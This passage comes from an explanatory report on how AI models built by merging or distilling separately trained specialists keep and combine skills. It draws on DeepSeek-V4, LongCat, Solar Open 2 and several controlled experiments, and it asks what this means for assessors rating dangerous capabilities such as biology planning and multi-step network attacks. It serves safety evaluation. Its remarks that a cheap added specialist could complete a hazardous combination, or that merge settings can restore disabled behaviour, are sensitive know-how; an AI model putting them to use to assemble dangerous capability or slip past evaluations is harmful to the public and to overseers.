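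That model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the team ran each experiment once, so the result is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do. The two studies also tested different skills. Belcamino and colleagues required the model to write the whole plan, while the orchestrator only had to choose the next repair, and ordinary software did the search. Choosing what to fix next may carry over to new subjects more easily than writing a whole plan.

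Another possibility is that the general method carries over but works well only when the planner knows enough to notice and repair its mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from logistics. When the models received feedback from a planning program, the rate at which their problem descriptions led to a successful plan rose from about 13% to about 78%. The likely reason is that the models could now repair descriptions that were grammatically correct but wrong about the domain, for instance by adding missing connections between places. Most of the failures were therefore factual errors about the domain. But the models had the planning program's feedback to show that something was wrong, which suggests that a planner needs less knowledge of its own if its surroundings reveal its mistakes.

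Network attacks often provide that kind of feedback within seconds, as in the capture-the-flag experiment that Chacko and colleagues reanalysed. Laboratory work often doesn't, because a mistake may show up days later as a failed experiment, and someone needs to know biology to guess why it failed. Planning could therefore be nearly portable for cyber operations and much less so for biology, even in the same model.

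It is also unclear whether teaching a model all the individual steps would teach it to plan. In the controlled environment of *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), models that had learned only single skills struggled to combine them into long plans. Adding a small amount of long-task data during the first phase of training helped. Planning thus seems to need some training of its own, but perhaps not much.

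### Testing a planner that lacks hazardous knowledge

In an invented example, a planning specialist that knows almost no biology gets each step of a 100-step biology project right 95% of the time and repairs a tenth of its mistakes, so it finishes the project about 1% of the time. With good biological knowledge, it would get 99% of steps right, repair nine-tenths of its mistakes, and finish 90% of the time. A correct low rating for the planner alone could therefore be almost useless for predicting how well it would perform when combined with a biology specialist.

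An assessor could instead test the planner on long, harmless projects in a subject it knows well. That score is the better estimate of what the planner could do once someone supplies the biological knowledge, provided that planning skill transfers between subjects. If the skill is tied to the subjects in the training data, the score will overestimate what the planner could do in biology, and supplying facts won't be enough. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained had a full description of each unfamiliar subject in its prompt and still produced no valid plans.

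If the planner needs knowledge mainly to catch its mistakes, performance depends heavily on how the two specialists are joined. Under orchestration, the biology specialist can answer the planner's queries, but the planner has no reason to send one without some sign of a mistake. The combined system may then finish far less than 90% of the time. Having the biology specialist review every step could fix this without further training, so an assessor who tested only the question-and-answer arrangement could underrate the combination.

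Researchers could run a harmless version of this test. Rathi and Radford have already trained models with most medical text filtered out. Researchers could train a larger planner the same way and give it a long medical task with planted mistakes. They could then count how many mistakes it repairs alone, how many it repairs when it can ask a medical specialist questions, and how many it repairs when the specialist reviews every step.

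## A general model assembled from specialists: DeepSeek-V4 and its relatives

Several developers already build their main general-purpose models by training specialists in ordinary skills and then joining them, though joining a planner to a biology or medical specialist is still a proposal. These models, and some controlled experiments on smaller ones, are the best evidence so far on whether a combined model keeps skills that were trained separately.

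### How DeepSeek built its V4 models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, on 33 trillion tokens of general data. It then trained specialists from this base model for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent work (using software tools over many steps) and instruction following. DeepSeek gave each specialist supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain, then reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that domain. It also trained specialists to reason at different lengths by varying how strongly it penalised long answers.

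More than ten specialists then served as teachers for a single student. The student minimises

L(θ) = w₁ × KL(student ‖ specialist₁) + w₂ × KL(student ‖ specialist₂) + … + w_N × KL(student ‖ specialist_N)

where θ stands for the student's weights, N is the number of specialists, and each w is the importance DeepSeek gives to a specialist. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the specialist's probabilities for the next token, on answers that the student writes. Although the formula includes every specialist, DeepSeek explains that the student learns from whichever one suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem.

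Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Many earlier systems estimated the divergence from only the token the student wrote. Before that training, the estimate in this example would be −0.59 half the time and 1.61 the other half, which is right on average but very noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000.

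In the previous generation, V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains at this stage. DeepSeek claims that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed training or merging weights, but it doesn't publish the specialists' scores. V4-Pro is a strong model, solving 80.6% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But that score doesn't show how much of the coding specialist's skill V4-Pro learned, because the specialist might have scored 81% or 90%.

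### Three related models

The Chinese company Meituan merged its specialists' weights instead. Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that combines three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for agent work. Meituan had found that the domains often interfered with each other when it used reinforcement learning on all three together. It attributes this to differences in answer length between domains, which made successive batches of training data very uneven.

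Before merging, Meituan rescaled the specialists' task vectors so that none would dominate. It also discarded a random share of each specialist's changes and erased changes that opposed the majority direction. After the merge, it trained the model with more reinforcement learning on a broader range of tasks.

Meituan calls the result "nearly Pareto-optimal", meaning that hardly any domain could improve without another getting worse. However, it trained the agent specialist on mathematical problems that require tools, so that specialist had more in common with the science and mathematics specialist than its name suggests. Merging them successfully is therefore weaker evidence than merging two less similar specialists would be.

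Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters, distilled from twelve specialists. Eight cover reasoning and tool use, and four cover instruction following, human preferences, safety and abstention. During distillation, each prompt goes to exactly one specialist, so the computation the specialists do doesn't grow with their number. A developer with such a system could add a thirteenth specialist with little more computation than it takes to train it.

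When safety is trained into a separate specialist, the coding specialist's refusals give an assessor a poor guide to how the finished model will respond to a harmful request, because the coding specialist didn't have that safety training. The finished model might refuse more often than the coding specialist, or less often than the safety specialist. Meituan was evidently concerned about the second possibility, since its last round of reinforcement learning was partly meant to stop safety from getting worse after the merge.

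Upstage also decided not to reward the student for correct answers during distillation. It wanted the student to match the specialists and accepted giving up a chance to surpass them. Like DeepSeek, Upstage doesn't report the specialists' scores. Its new model is far better than its predecessor at agent tasks, but Upstage also changed the architecture and the training data, so the improvement can't be credited to the specialists alone.

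Cohere, a Canadian developer, took the simplest approach with Command A in 2025. It averaged the weights of several specialists after supervised fine-tuning, trained new specialists from the result with reinforcement learning, and averaged those too.

### How much training the specialists share

The specialists behind each of these models have a common starting point, but some branch off later than others:

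| Model | Where the specialists branch off | How the developer joined them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | After general pre-training | Distillation |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | After supervised fine-tuning | Merging, then reinforcement learning |
| Solar Open 2 | After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in several domains | Distillation |
| Command A | After general instruction training, and again after the first merge | Merging, twice |

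DeepSeek doesn't report what share of its computation went into the specialists. The nearest figure comes from Meituan, which used nearly 20% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Reinforcement learning therefore took at most a sixth of the combined computation for the two stages. The specialists took less than that, because the reinforcement learning total includes a final round after they were merged. At least five-sixths of the combined computation went into weights that Meituan's three specialists shared.

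A shared base makes merging possible and also gives every specialist whatever skill at integration the base already has. Success with such closely related models is therefore weak evidence about specialists that different organisations train from different bases.

Some researchers have tried joining specialists with less shared training. In Branch-Train-MiX, researchers at Meta trained copies of one model separately on mathematics, code and encyclopedia text. They placed part of each copy side by side in a new network, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the network to choose among the parts. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't need that final joint training. Each owner of private data trains a module alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and the modules can then work together in one network. Someone can therefore add a module after an assessor has tested the network,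 and the earlier rating wouldn't cover the expanded network.

Both methods still begin with a common model. Distillation requires the student and the specialist to divide text into the same tokens, so that their probabilities can be compared directly, but in principle their weights needn't match. Distillation is therefore the more plausible way to combine specialists with different origins, although none of the large models described here was built that way.

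### Five specialists joined in three ways

The missing specialist scores matter less because *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment. The researchers, from Fudan University and Tencent, trained five specialists from a model with 4 billion parameters and another five from a model with 8 billion. The domains were mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and agent work. Every specialist learned by reinforcement learning from answers that a program or test could check.

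Wu and colleagues then made three kinds of general model. They merged the specialists by multiplying each of the five task vectors by 0.6 and adding them all to the base model. They distilled the specialists into one student model. They trained the third kind by reinforcement learning on a mixture of the five datasets, without using the specialists.

The table gives some results for the 4-billion-parameter model, then the averages over all eight tests for both model sizes. Scores are percentages, averaged over 32 answers per question. Each figure in the specialist column comes from the specialist trained for that domain, so the column covers several models.

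| | Base | Specialist in its own domain | Merged | Jointly trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 59.6 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
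| Use of tools (BFCL v3) | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Average of all eight, 4 billion | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Average of all eight, 8 billion | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |

On average, the combined models perform almost as well as a set of five specialist models in which every question goes to the right specialist. Each combined model is a single model, and the user doesn't have to know which skill a question calls for.

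Each of the five small specialists averaged between 58.3 and 58.9 across all eight tests, barely above the base model's 57.0. Merging them raised the average to 63.7. An assessor who tested only the individual specialists would have found little to worry about, and using the best specialist's average to predict the merged model's would have missed most of the gain.

Adding up the specialists' gains over the base gives a much better forecast. The five gains in average score total 8.2 points, and the merged model gained 6.7, or 82% of that. For the larger model, the gains total 14.3 points and the merged model gained 11.7, also 82%. The identical percentages are probably a coincidence, but both results suggest that separate gains mostly add up when the specialists are this closely related. Some shortfall is to be expected, because when two specialists both improve at science, the total counts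 their shared improvement twice.

A combined model can outscore a specialist even in the specialist's own domain. The merged model beat the mathematics specialist on AIME 2026 by 3.2 points at the smaller size and 3.4 at the larger. The jointly trained model beat the specialist by 7.3 points at the larger size, despite training on about two-thirds as many mathematics problems. The distilled model stayed close to its teachers, as it was trained to do.

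### Which skills help or harm each other

Training in mathematics, science or coding mostly improved performance in the other two as well. The small mathematics specialist scored 61.8 on the science test, almost as high as the science specialist's 62.2. Mathematics training helped science more than science training helped mathematics. At the larger size, mathematics training again raised the science score nearly as much as science training did, but science training raised the score on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, only from 14.6 to 19.1, while mathematics training raised it to 39.9.

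Training in instruction following and agent work had little effect on those three domains, and neither helped the other. The small instruction-following specialist scored 54.1 on tool use, 9.8 points below its base. At the larger size, the drop was less than one point.

Merging mostly undid the damage. The small merged model scored 71.8 at using tools, almost the same as the agent specialist, even though the instruction-following specialist scored 54.1. The ability that specialist had lost was available from another one, so an assessor would have been wrong to treat its low score as a sign of safety or to expect it to weaken the merged model.

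Wu and colleagues found a similar grouping in the weights. They measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of task vectors, which is 1 when training changed two specialists' weights in the same direction and 0 when the changes are perpendicular. In a middle layer of the smaller model, the cosine was 0.022 for mathematics and science and 0.010 for mathematics and coding. Its absolute value was at most 0.0023 for every pair that included instruction following or agent work.

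These cosines are small, but two random directions in a layer with about 100 million weights would typically have a cosine of only around 0.0001. The mathematics and science specialists therefore moved in directions that were nearly perpendicular but still far more alike than chance would produce.

Because the five task vectors are nearly perpendicular, adding them with a coefficient of 0.6 leaves about 60% of each specialist's weight changes in place. Wu and colleagues use this to explain the weak result on IFBench, where the small merged model kept 57% of the specialist's gain. The merge also removes part of the mathematics, science and coding specialists' changes, but training in each of these areas helps with the others, which makes up for the loss.

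The explanation fits agent work less well. Agent work is just as separate from the other domains in the weights, yet the small merged model kept 95% of the agent specialist's gain at using tools. A test score doesn't have to fall in proportion to the weights, so apparently only some skills survive at 60% strength. An assessor can't tell from the angle between task vectors alone how much of a skill survives.

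### How the method changes what survives

The loss on IFBench also depends on how the specialists are joined. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used the same five domains and a different 4-billion-parameter model. Its instruction-following specialist scored 59.5 on IFBench, up from 38.4 before specialist training. A plain average of the five specialists scored only 40.8. Adding the task vectors with a larger coefficient raised the score to 61.6, slightly above the specialist's.

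In the same study, instruction-following training also raised the score on AIME 2024 by nearly 12 points, so the near-independence that Wu and colleagues found between the two skills doesn't always hold. The starting model had been fine-tuned differently, which may have left more room for improvement from any kind of further training.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) had more trouble in *Open-MOPD*, where they distilled specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following into a student model with 3 billion parameters. The student kept only 35.6% of the specialists' average gain, and instruction following suffered most. The main cause was that answers to instruction-following prompts were short. Such prompts were 20.3% of the training total, but their answers supplied only 0.99% of the tokens from which the student learned.

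They raised the share to 83.4% by dividing the training tokens more fairly among the domains, directing more effort to whichever domain lagged furthest behind its teacher, and updating the student's probabilities more often. The specialists were the same. An assessor who had tested only the first student could have concluded that the skills didn't combine well, when the training had neglected one of them.

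The next table sets the three studies side by side. It shows how much of the specialists' average gain each method kept, where 100% means matching every specialist in its own domain on average:

| | Plain average of weights | Scaled sum of task vectors | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 4 billion | 25% | 97% | 91% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8 billion | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4 billion | 47% | 100% | 111% |
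| Gao and colleagues, 3 billion | 33% | 72% | 36%, then 83% |

The plain average does badly in every row because averaging five specialists multiplies each one's task vector by 0.2, which dilutes most of what it learned. With twelve specialists, the multiplier would be only 0.08. The scaled sum combines the same task vectors with a larger multiplier. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it kept nearly all of the gain, while the plain average kept about a fifth.

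This is a problem for any assessor who merges specialists to test whether they are dangerous together. One poor merge shows very little, because someone else can change a single number and try again in minutes. The poor merges of Liang and colleagues may have had a deeper cause, since heavy training had made those specialists diverge. But a low score for one merging recipe doesn't establish the most that the specialists can do together.

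A larger multiplier can also bring back behaviour that a developer has switched off. Wu and colleagues had turned off the 8-billion-parameter model's mode for reasoning at length before answering. As they raised the multiplier from 0.3 to 1.0, the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens, and the share of answers containing a reasoning trace rose from almost none to about 66%. They chose 0.6 to keep this from distorting the comparison.

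### New abilities or greater reliability?

All of the combined models scored higher than the base model when given one attempt at each mathematics problem. A model can raise this score by solving new problems or by more reliably solving ones the base model could already solve. To distinguish these, Wu and colleagues gave the smaller models up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct.

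With one attempt, the specialist and the combined models were 4.5 to 6.9 points ahead of the base. The combined models' lead shrank with every increase in the number of attempts, and at 32 none of them was distinguishable from the base. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, it solves it at least once in 32 independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − q)³²

Raising q from 20% to 40% doubles the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt, but it raises the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts only from 99.9% to almost 100%. If a combined model could solve a problem that the base model never could, the gap between them would remain even after many attempts. The combined models don't seem to have gained many such problems.

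The two contests have only 60 problems between them, so a handful of newly solvable problems could have gone unnoticed. The result also covers only mathematics at one model size. Still, it is consistent with how the specialists learned, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts that the model already makes occasionally, and five specialists from one base have few solutions that the base lacks. Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distillation can extend what a student can solve when its teacher has knowledge the student lacks, so specialists from a different base might have added more.

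Meituan found a different pattern in a trial with a small model, when it added more reasoning problems to the training data its specialists would share, before any specialist training began. The improvement was larger when the model had 64 or 128 attempts than when it had one. New abilities may therefore come mostly from the shared stage, and specialist training may make them reliable.

If so, an assessor could learn much about a future combined model before anyone trains a specialist, by testing the base model with many attempts per question. This works when a correct answer is easy to recognise. It would fail for a specialist that learns new facts, such as one trained on the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their base models. None of Wu and colleagues' five specialists was of that kind, and the combined models did no worse than the base model on a factual recall test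 outside their training.

Greater reliability can also be an important gain. On a task as long as the 32-step network attack, a small improvement on each step could double the number of complete attacks. A combined model that gets each step right more often can finish long tasks that its base would almost always fail, even if the base could already do each step some of the time.

### What the combinations cost

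Training all five of Wu and colleagues' specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours at the smaller size, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. On the 32 processors they had, that is about a week. The other costs were:

| GPU-hours | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training five specialists | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Merging them | Almost none | Almost none |
| Distilling them | 741 | 899 |
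| Joint training, without specialists | 3,042 | 3,138 |

Training the specialists accounts for 84% to 88% of the cost of the distilled model, excluding the base model's pre-training. A developer starting from scratch would save money by training one model on everything. *To Mix or To Merge* reached the same conclusion. Its joint training took 58.3% of the GPU-hours needed to train and distill the specialists.

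Someone who downloads four existing specialists has to train only the fifth. The small instruction-following specialist took 412 GPU-hours to train, or about 13 hours on the same 32 processors, and merging it with the others takes minutes. The specialist that takes the least compute to train could be the one that completes a dangerous combination, and the person who adds it doesn't need the resources of the developer who trained the others.

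### One specialist for each prompt

These experiments show that one model can keep several separately trained skills at close to full strength, as long as the specialists share a base and are combined competently. This makes the three-part system imagined at the beginning more worrying, because its biology, troubleshooting and planning skills are unlikely to weaken each other in one model. An assessor should expect the combined model to score roughly as well in each domain as the best specialist.

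The main tests in all three comparisons score one domain at a time, so they do not measure whether the skills work together. Distillation has a similar limit, because the student learns from only one specialist on each prompt. If a prompt combines a hard mathematics problem with strict rules about wording, that specialist may be poor at one of the two.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack than expected from its scores on narrow cyber tasks. The way DeepSeek assembled the model could be the cause, but the attack may instead have required a skill that no specialist had. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same test on the specialists and on a version of V4-Pro trained jointly from the same base.

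## Tasks that need two separately trained skills at once

A combined model can keep most of its specialists' separate skills, but a biology project or a network attack would require using several of those skills together. Researchers have tested a few combined models on tasks that need more than one skill, with conflicting results. In one experiment, the combined model solved more problems than seemed possible given its specialists' scores. In another, the combined model learned both skills but was hardly better than its base model at tasks that needed them together.

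### Word problems solved by writing a program

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-7b, a small model that is very weak by current standards. They trained one adapter on mathematics problems and another on general programming exercises, then tested the model on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems with large numbers. In one, a grandmother cuts each of five pies into 425,558 pieces, the guests leave 14, and the model has to say how many they took. Small models are bad at such sums, so the model writes a short program and a computer runs it. This takes mathematics to set up the problem and coding to write the program.

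Prabhakar and colleagues joined the adapters as a weighted sum, much like a merge of task vectors, but with separate coefficients for each layer of the network. They learned the coefficients from a small sample, about 5%, of the two original training sets, while leaving the adapters themselves alone. Setting every coefficient to one half worked less well. The models solved these percentages of the problems:

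| | Without mathematics adapter | With mathematics adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without code adapter | 5.91 | 14.18 |
| With code adapter | 8.04 | 21.11 |

A single larger adapter trained on the two datasets mixed together solved about 18.8%, so training the skills separately and then joining them worked slightly better.

The mathematics adapter scored 8.27 points above the base model, and the code adapter 2.13 points above it. An assessor who had only the specialists' scores might have added these gains and predicted 16.3% for the joined model. The joined model did considerably better, and Prabhakar and colleagues call the improvement "super-linear".

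But addition is a poor forecast for a task that needs both skills. If the chances of success on each component multiply, the gains should multiply too. The mathematics adapter made the base model 2.40 times as successful and the code adapter made it 1.36 times as successful, so the pair should solve

5.91% × 2.40 × 1.36 ≈ 19.3%

That is less than two points below the actual score. Most of the apparent surplus is expected when two skills are complementary, and the assessor could have predicted it from the separate scores.

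### Did the joined model solve problems that neither specialist could?

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the joined model must have combined the two specialists' knowledge, because it solved problems that neither specialist had solved. The base model solved 5.91% of the problems. If the mathematics specialist solved another 8.27% and the code specialist another 2.13%, the specialists solved at most 16.31% between them. The joined model solved 21.11%, so it alone solved at least 4.8% of the problems, or about 63. Prabhakar and colleagues round this to 5%.

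The argument depends on each specialist still solving everything the base model had solved. This assumption is described as reasonable in a footnote, but narrow training often damages other abilities. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, for example, a small instruction-following specialist lost almost ten points on tool use. Without the assumption, the specialists might have solved entirely different problems, for a combined total of 14.18% + 8.04% = 22.22%. That is more than the joined model solved, so the minimum of 5% would no longer hold.

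But two models trained from one base very likely solved some of the same problems. If the specialists shared more than 1.11% of the test, or about 15 problems, the joined model must have solved at least one new problem. They probably shared at least that many easy ones. The joined model therefore likely solved something new, but the 5% figure depends on the assumption. A list of the problems each model solved would show how many new ones the joined model solved.

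The joined model may also have scored higher simply because it was better at producing usable code. An answer counts only if the program runs and returns the right number. The prompt included eight worked examples of problems solved by program, yet the model trained on mixed data sometimes didn't write a program. The merged models wrote one more than 99% of the time. If the mixed-data model failed to write a program for 11% of the problems and otherwise matched the joined model, it would score 18.8% rather than 21.1%.

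The learned combination must have been better at something besides the format. Prabhakar and colleagues tried three other ways of merging the adapters, which also produced programs almost every time, but all three scored lower than the mixed-data model. Still, much of the learned combination's advantage over the mathematics specialist could have come from a modest improvement in coding.

An assessor shouldn't find that explanation very reassuring. A specialist that can work out the answer but can't express it in a usable form will get a low score, and a cheap adapter from an unrelated field might fix the problem. Much the same is true of a biology specialist that can plan an experiment but can't program the laboratory robot.

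### Other pairs, and a third adapter

For another pair in *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar and colleagues trained one adapter on open biology textbooks and one on reading comprehension, then asked 200 biomedical questions, each with a passage containing the answer. GPT-4 compared the models' answers. The model combining both adapters did best, but the reading adapter alone did about six times as well as the textbook adapter alone. With the passage in the prompt, the ability to use it mattered much more than knowing biology.

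This test compared the joined model with a weaker comparison model. Ordinary mixed training had worked badly with textbooks, so the team trained the comparison model on the textbooks first and on reading afterwards. It could have forgotten some of what it learned from the textbooks during the second stage.

Adding a third adapter reversed the result. The team trained every adapter on the same task, counting the words in a sentence that contain a given letter, but gave each one a different prompt layout. They then tested the combinations on layouts that none of the adapters had seen. Merging two adapters sometimes worked well and sometimes failed, but with three, every merging method did worse than training on mixed data.

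Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that mixed data is probably still best when a task needs many skills. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment used three layouts of the same question, which barely count as separate skills. It is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if someone combined separate adapters for biology, troubleshooting and planning.

### How many attempts did each side get?

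*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader claim that merged models can solve problems their parents missed. A team at the Japanese company Sakana AI started with several fine-tuned versions of one base model. They merged these in pairs, added a little random noise to the weights, kept the models that could solve the most varied tasks, and repeated the process over many generations. Another model wrote the tasks.

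The paper shows three benchmark questions that at least one merged model answered correctly and none of the comparison models did. Up to eight merged models had one attempt each. Among the comparison models, the general-purpose parent had eight attempts, while the mathematics specialist, the coding specialist and a much larger 72-billion-parameter model had one each. The comparison models had more attempts in total, but the mathematics specialist might have solved the mathematics question with eight attempts.

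Equal numbers of attempts wouldn't make hand-picked examples convincing either. Suppose every model on both sides has a 10% chance of answering a certain question correctly. Eight attempts by merged models will include a success while eight attempts by a parent all fail with probability

(1 − 0.9⁸) × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.25

Even if the models were equally good, about a quarter of such questions would look like new abilities, and another quarter would look like abilities that merging had destroyed.

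Whole benchmarks are a better guide. Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right. Across four families of models, eight merged models beat eight attempts by the general-purpose parent by an average of 2.04 points. Most of that gain came from one family, DeepSeek V1, which improved by 7.04 points. The other three improved by an average of 0.37 points, and one of them did worse.

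Three merged models also covered 3.99 points more than the three original specialists with one attempt each, again mostly because of DeepSeek V1. Coverage assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among several. When the team used an automatic method to pick one answer, the merged models did slightly worse than the specialists in three of the four families.

Answer length affected at least one of the three examples. Answers longer than 1,024 tokens often counted as wrong, and most of the comparison models' answers to a physics question ran over that length. The merged models had been selected under a 512-token limit, which gave them an advantage unrelated to physics.

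Simpler merges seldom outperform both parent models. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged a general Qwen2.5 model with versions specialised in mathematics or code. The merged models usually scored between their two parents, and on hard mathematics they scored below both. Few of these tests deliberately combined the parents' specialties, so they are weak evidence about tasks that need both skills. They do suggest that merging alone doesn't reliably produce new abilities.

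### Distilled models on composed tasks

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used multi-teacher distillation, the method behind DeepSeek-V4, to teach an 8-billion-parameter model pairs of skills. The teachers were existing models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on both skills together.

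Distillation worked well on the component tests. In the pairing of mathematics with long documents, the student's score rose from 83.4 to 95.5 on school mathematics and from 40.5 to 56.2 on questions about long documents. In each of the three pairings, the student's average on the component tests was about 96% of the teachers'. The results on composed tasks were much less impressive:

| Skills | Composed task | Base | Distilled | Jointly trained | Best teacher |
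|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and agent work | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.63 | 8.05 | 7.79 | 9.84 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Average of two tests | 53.1 | 55.2 | about 50 | about 73 |
| Code and long documents | Questions about large bodies of code | 44 | 44 | 46 | 58 |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Wang and colleagues report.)

The student scored 18.2%, 24.3% and 24.1% below the best teacher in the three pairings. These percentages are relative to the teacher's score, so the 18.2% gap on SWE-bench Verified is 1.79 points. The average for mathematics and long documents includes both a gain and a loss. On DocMath, which asks for calculations based on long specialist documents, the student's score rose from 55.38 to 60.63. On GSM-Infinite, which puts mathematics problems into long texts, its score fell from 50.88 to 49.75.

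An assessor who expected the student to also reach 96% of the best teacher's score on the composed tasks would have overestimated the student every time. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the distilled and jointly trained models differ by about one problem. The scores for questions about code are all multiples of two, which fits a test with 50 questions. If so, the jointly trained model leads by only one question there, while the best teacher leads the student by seven.

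Wang and colleagues also distilled students from only one teacher each. On the questions about code, the coding teacher's student scored 42, the long-document teacher's student scored 40, and the student of both scored 44. Learning both skills may therefore have been slightly better than learning one, but it only returned the model to its starting score.

The teachers in this study were also about four times the student's size and already better than it at the composed tasks, unlike the low-rated specialists that would worry an assessor. An assessor who rated these teachers separately would have overestimated the combination, whereas with low-rated specialists the concern is underestimating it.

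### An arithmetic test with weak specialists

Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to the case of low-rated specialists. They trained a tiny three-layer network to apply arithmetic operators. Each operator multiplies a number, adds a constant and keeps the remainder after division. For example, operator A might turn x into the last digit of 3x + 1, and operator B might turn it into the last digit of 2x + 5. Applying A to 4 gives 3, and applying B to that gives 1.

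The network first learned a set of operators that did not include A or B. One specialist then learned to apply A once or twice in a row, and another learned to do the same with B. Each also saw a few examples that combined its operator with the earlier ones, but neither saw A combined with B. On problems that needed both A and B, the specialists succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time.

A student distilled from the two specialists succeeded 78% of the time with the operators in one order and 74% with them in the other. Joint training on the same components reached 93% and 90%, so distillation lost some of the ability but kept most of it. An assessor who tested the specialists separately would have had almost no warning of what they could do together.

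The few examples that joined the new operators to old ones may have been crucial. They gave the specialists practice in passing a result from one operator to the next, which the student could then learn from them. Language models trained on one domain at a time may get much less of this practice.

### What might be holding the students back

Wang and colleagues suspect that distillation has two bottlenecks. A teacher can't pass on an ability it lacks, and even a capable teacher can't demonstrate an ability on training prompts that don't require it. For instance, a student trained only on easy school mathematics never sees how the teacher handles a difficult competition problem, and it may even lose some of the base model's knowledge about such problems.

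The team tested this explanation on mathematics alone. In the first version, the teachers were mathematics specialists trained from the same base model as the students. The students matched the teachers on easier tests, but on competition problems the students scored 8.56 points below the base model on average, and the teachers scored 11.43 points below it.

Replacing the specialist teachers with the stronger 32-billion-parameter model reduced the students' loss to 2.96 points. The team then used the stronger teacher to train a student on 90% easy school problems and 10% problems from a broader collection. This student beat the base model on all five mathematics tests, including the competitions.

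That remedy takes few resources, but the comparison slightly favors it. For the hardest competitions, the last result counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, while the earlier losses use the average success rate across the eight attempts, and a model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

The team showed that broader training data worked on harder mathematics, but did not show whether it works on tasks that combine mathematics with another skill. It might close the gap on those tasks too, especially if some of the added prompts needed both skills. If it does, the poor results for code and long documents came from one training recipe and could disappear with a better one.

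### Why the two experiments disagree

The results for mathematics with code and for the distilled students look less contradictory when both are compared with joint training. Prabhakar and colleagues' joined model beat the mixed-data model by 2.3 points, and Wang and colleagues' students beat the jointly trained models by an average of 1.07 points. Both differences are small and favour training the skills separately. Much of the disagreement arises because Prabhakar and colleagues compared their joined model with weak specialists, while Wang and colleagues compared their students with much larger, stronger teachers.

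The base models also had different amounts to gain. Llama-7b could solve few of the word problems, so almost any training in mathematics helped. Qwen3-8B, the base for the distilled students, had already been trained extensively in mathematics, coding and tool use, so further narrow training could more easily damage its existing skills.

Repairing real software also requires the model to do more of the work of combining the skills itself than *LoRA Soups* did. In *LoRA Soups*, eight examples in the prompt showed the model how to turn a word problem into a program. The model had to do this once per problem, and the computer did the arithmetic. Software repair has no such fixed pattern. The model has to decide what to read, what to change and when to test, and it may switch between these many times.

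How the specialists are joined may also matter. Merged adapters are all active on every problem, while distillation trains the student on one teacher's answers at a time. But the jointly trained models also fell well short of the best teachers, so distillation can't be the only cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations by joining the same specialists through both merging and distillation, then testing the combined models on the same composed tasks.

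### Practising the combination

Joint training in these experiments usually meant practising two skills alternately, not together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole tasks. A single step might be inserting a number into a list. In a whole task, the model might have to start with the list 1, 2, 3, insert a 4 before the 3, delete the first number, and insert a 5 in second place, which leaves 2, 5, 4, 3.

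Training models on single steps improved those steps but did little for whole tasks, while training on whole tasks improved both. The difference was greatest when the model had to work on separate branches and then combine the results. All the models were almost perfect at the individual steps of such tasks, but as the tasks got longer, the whole-task scores of models trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero.

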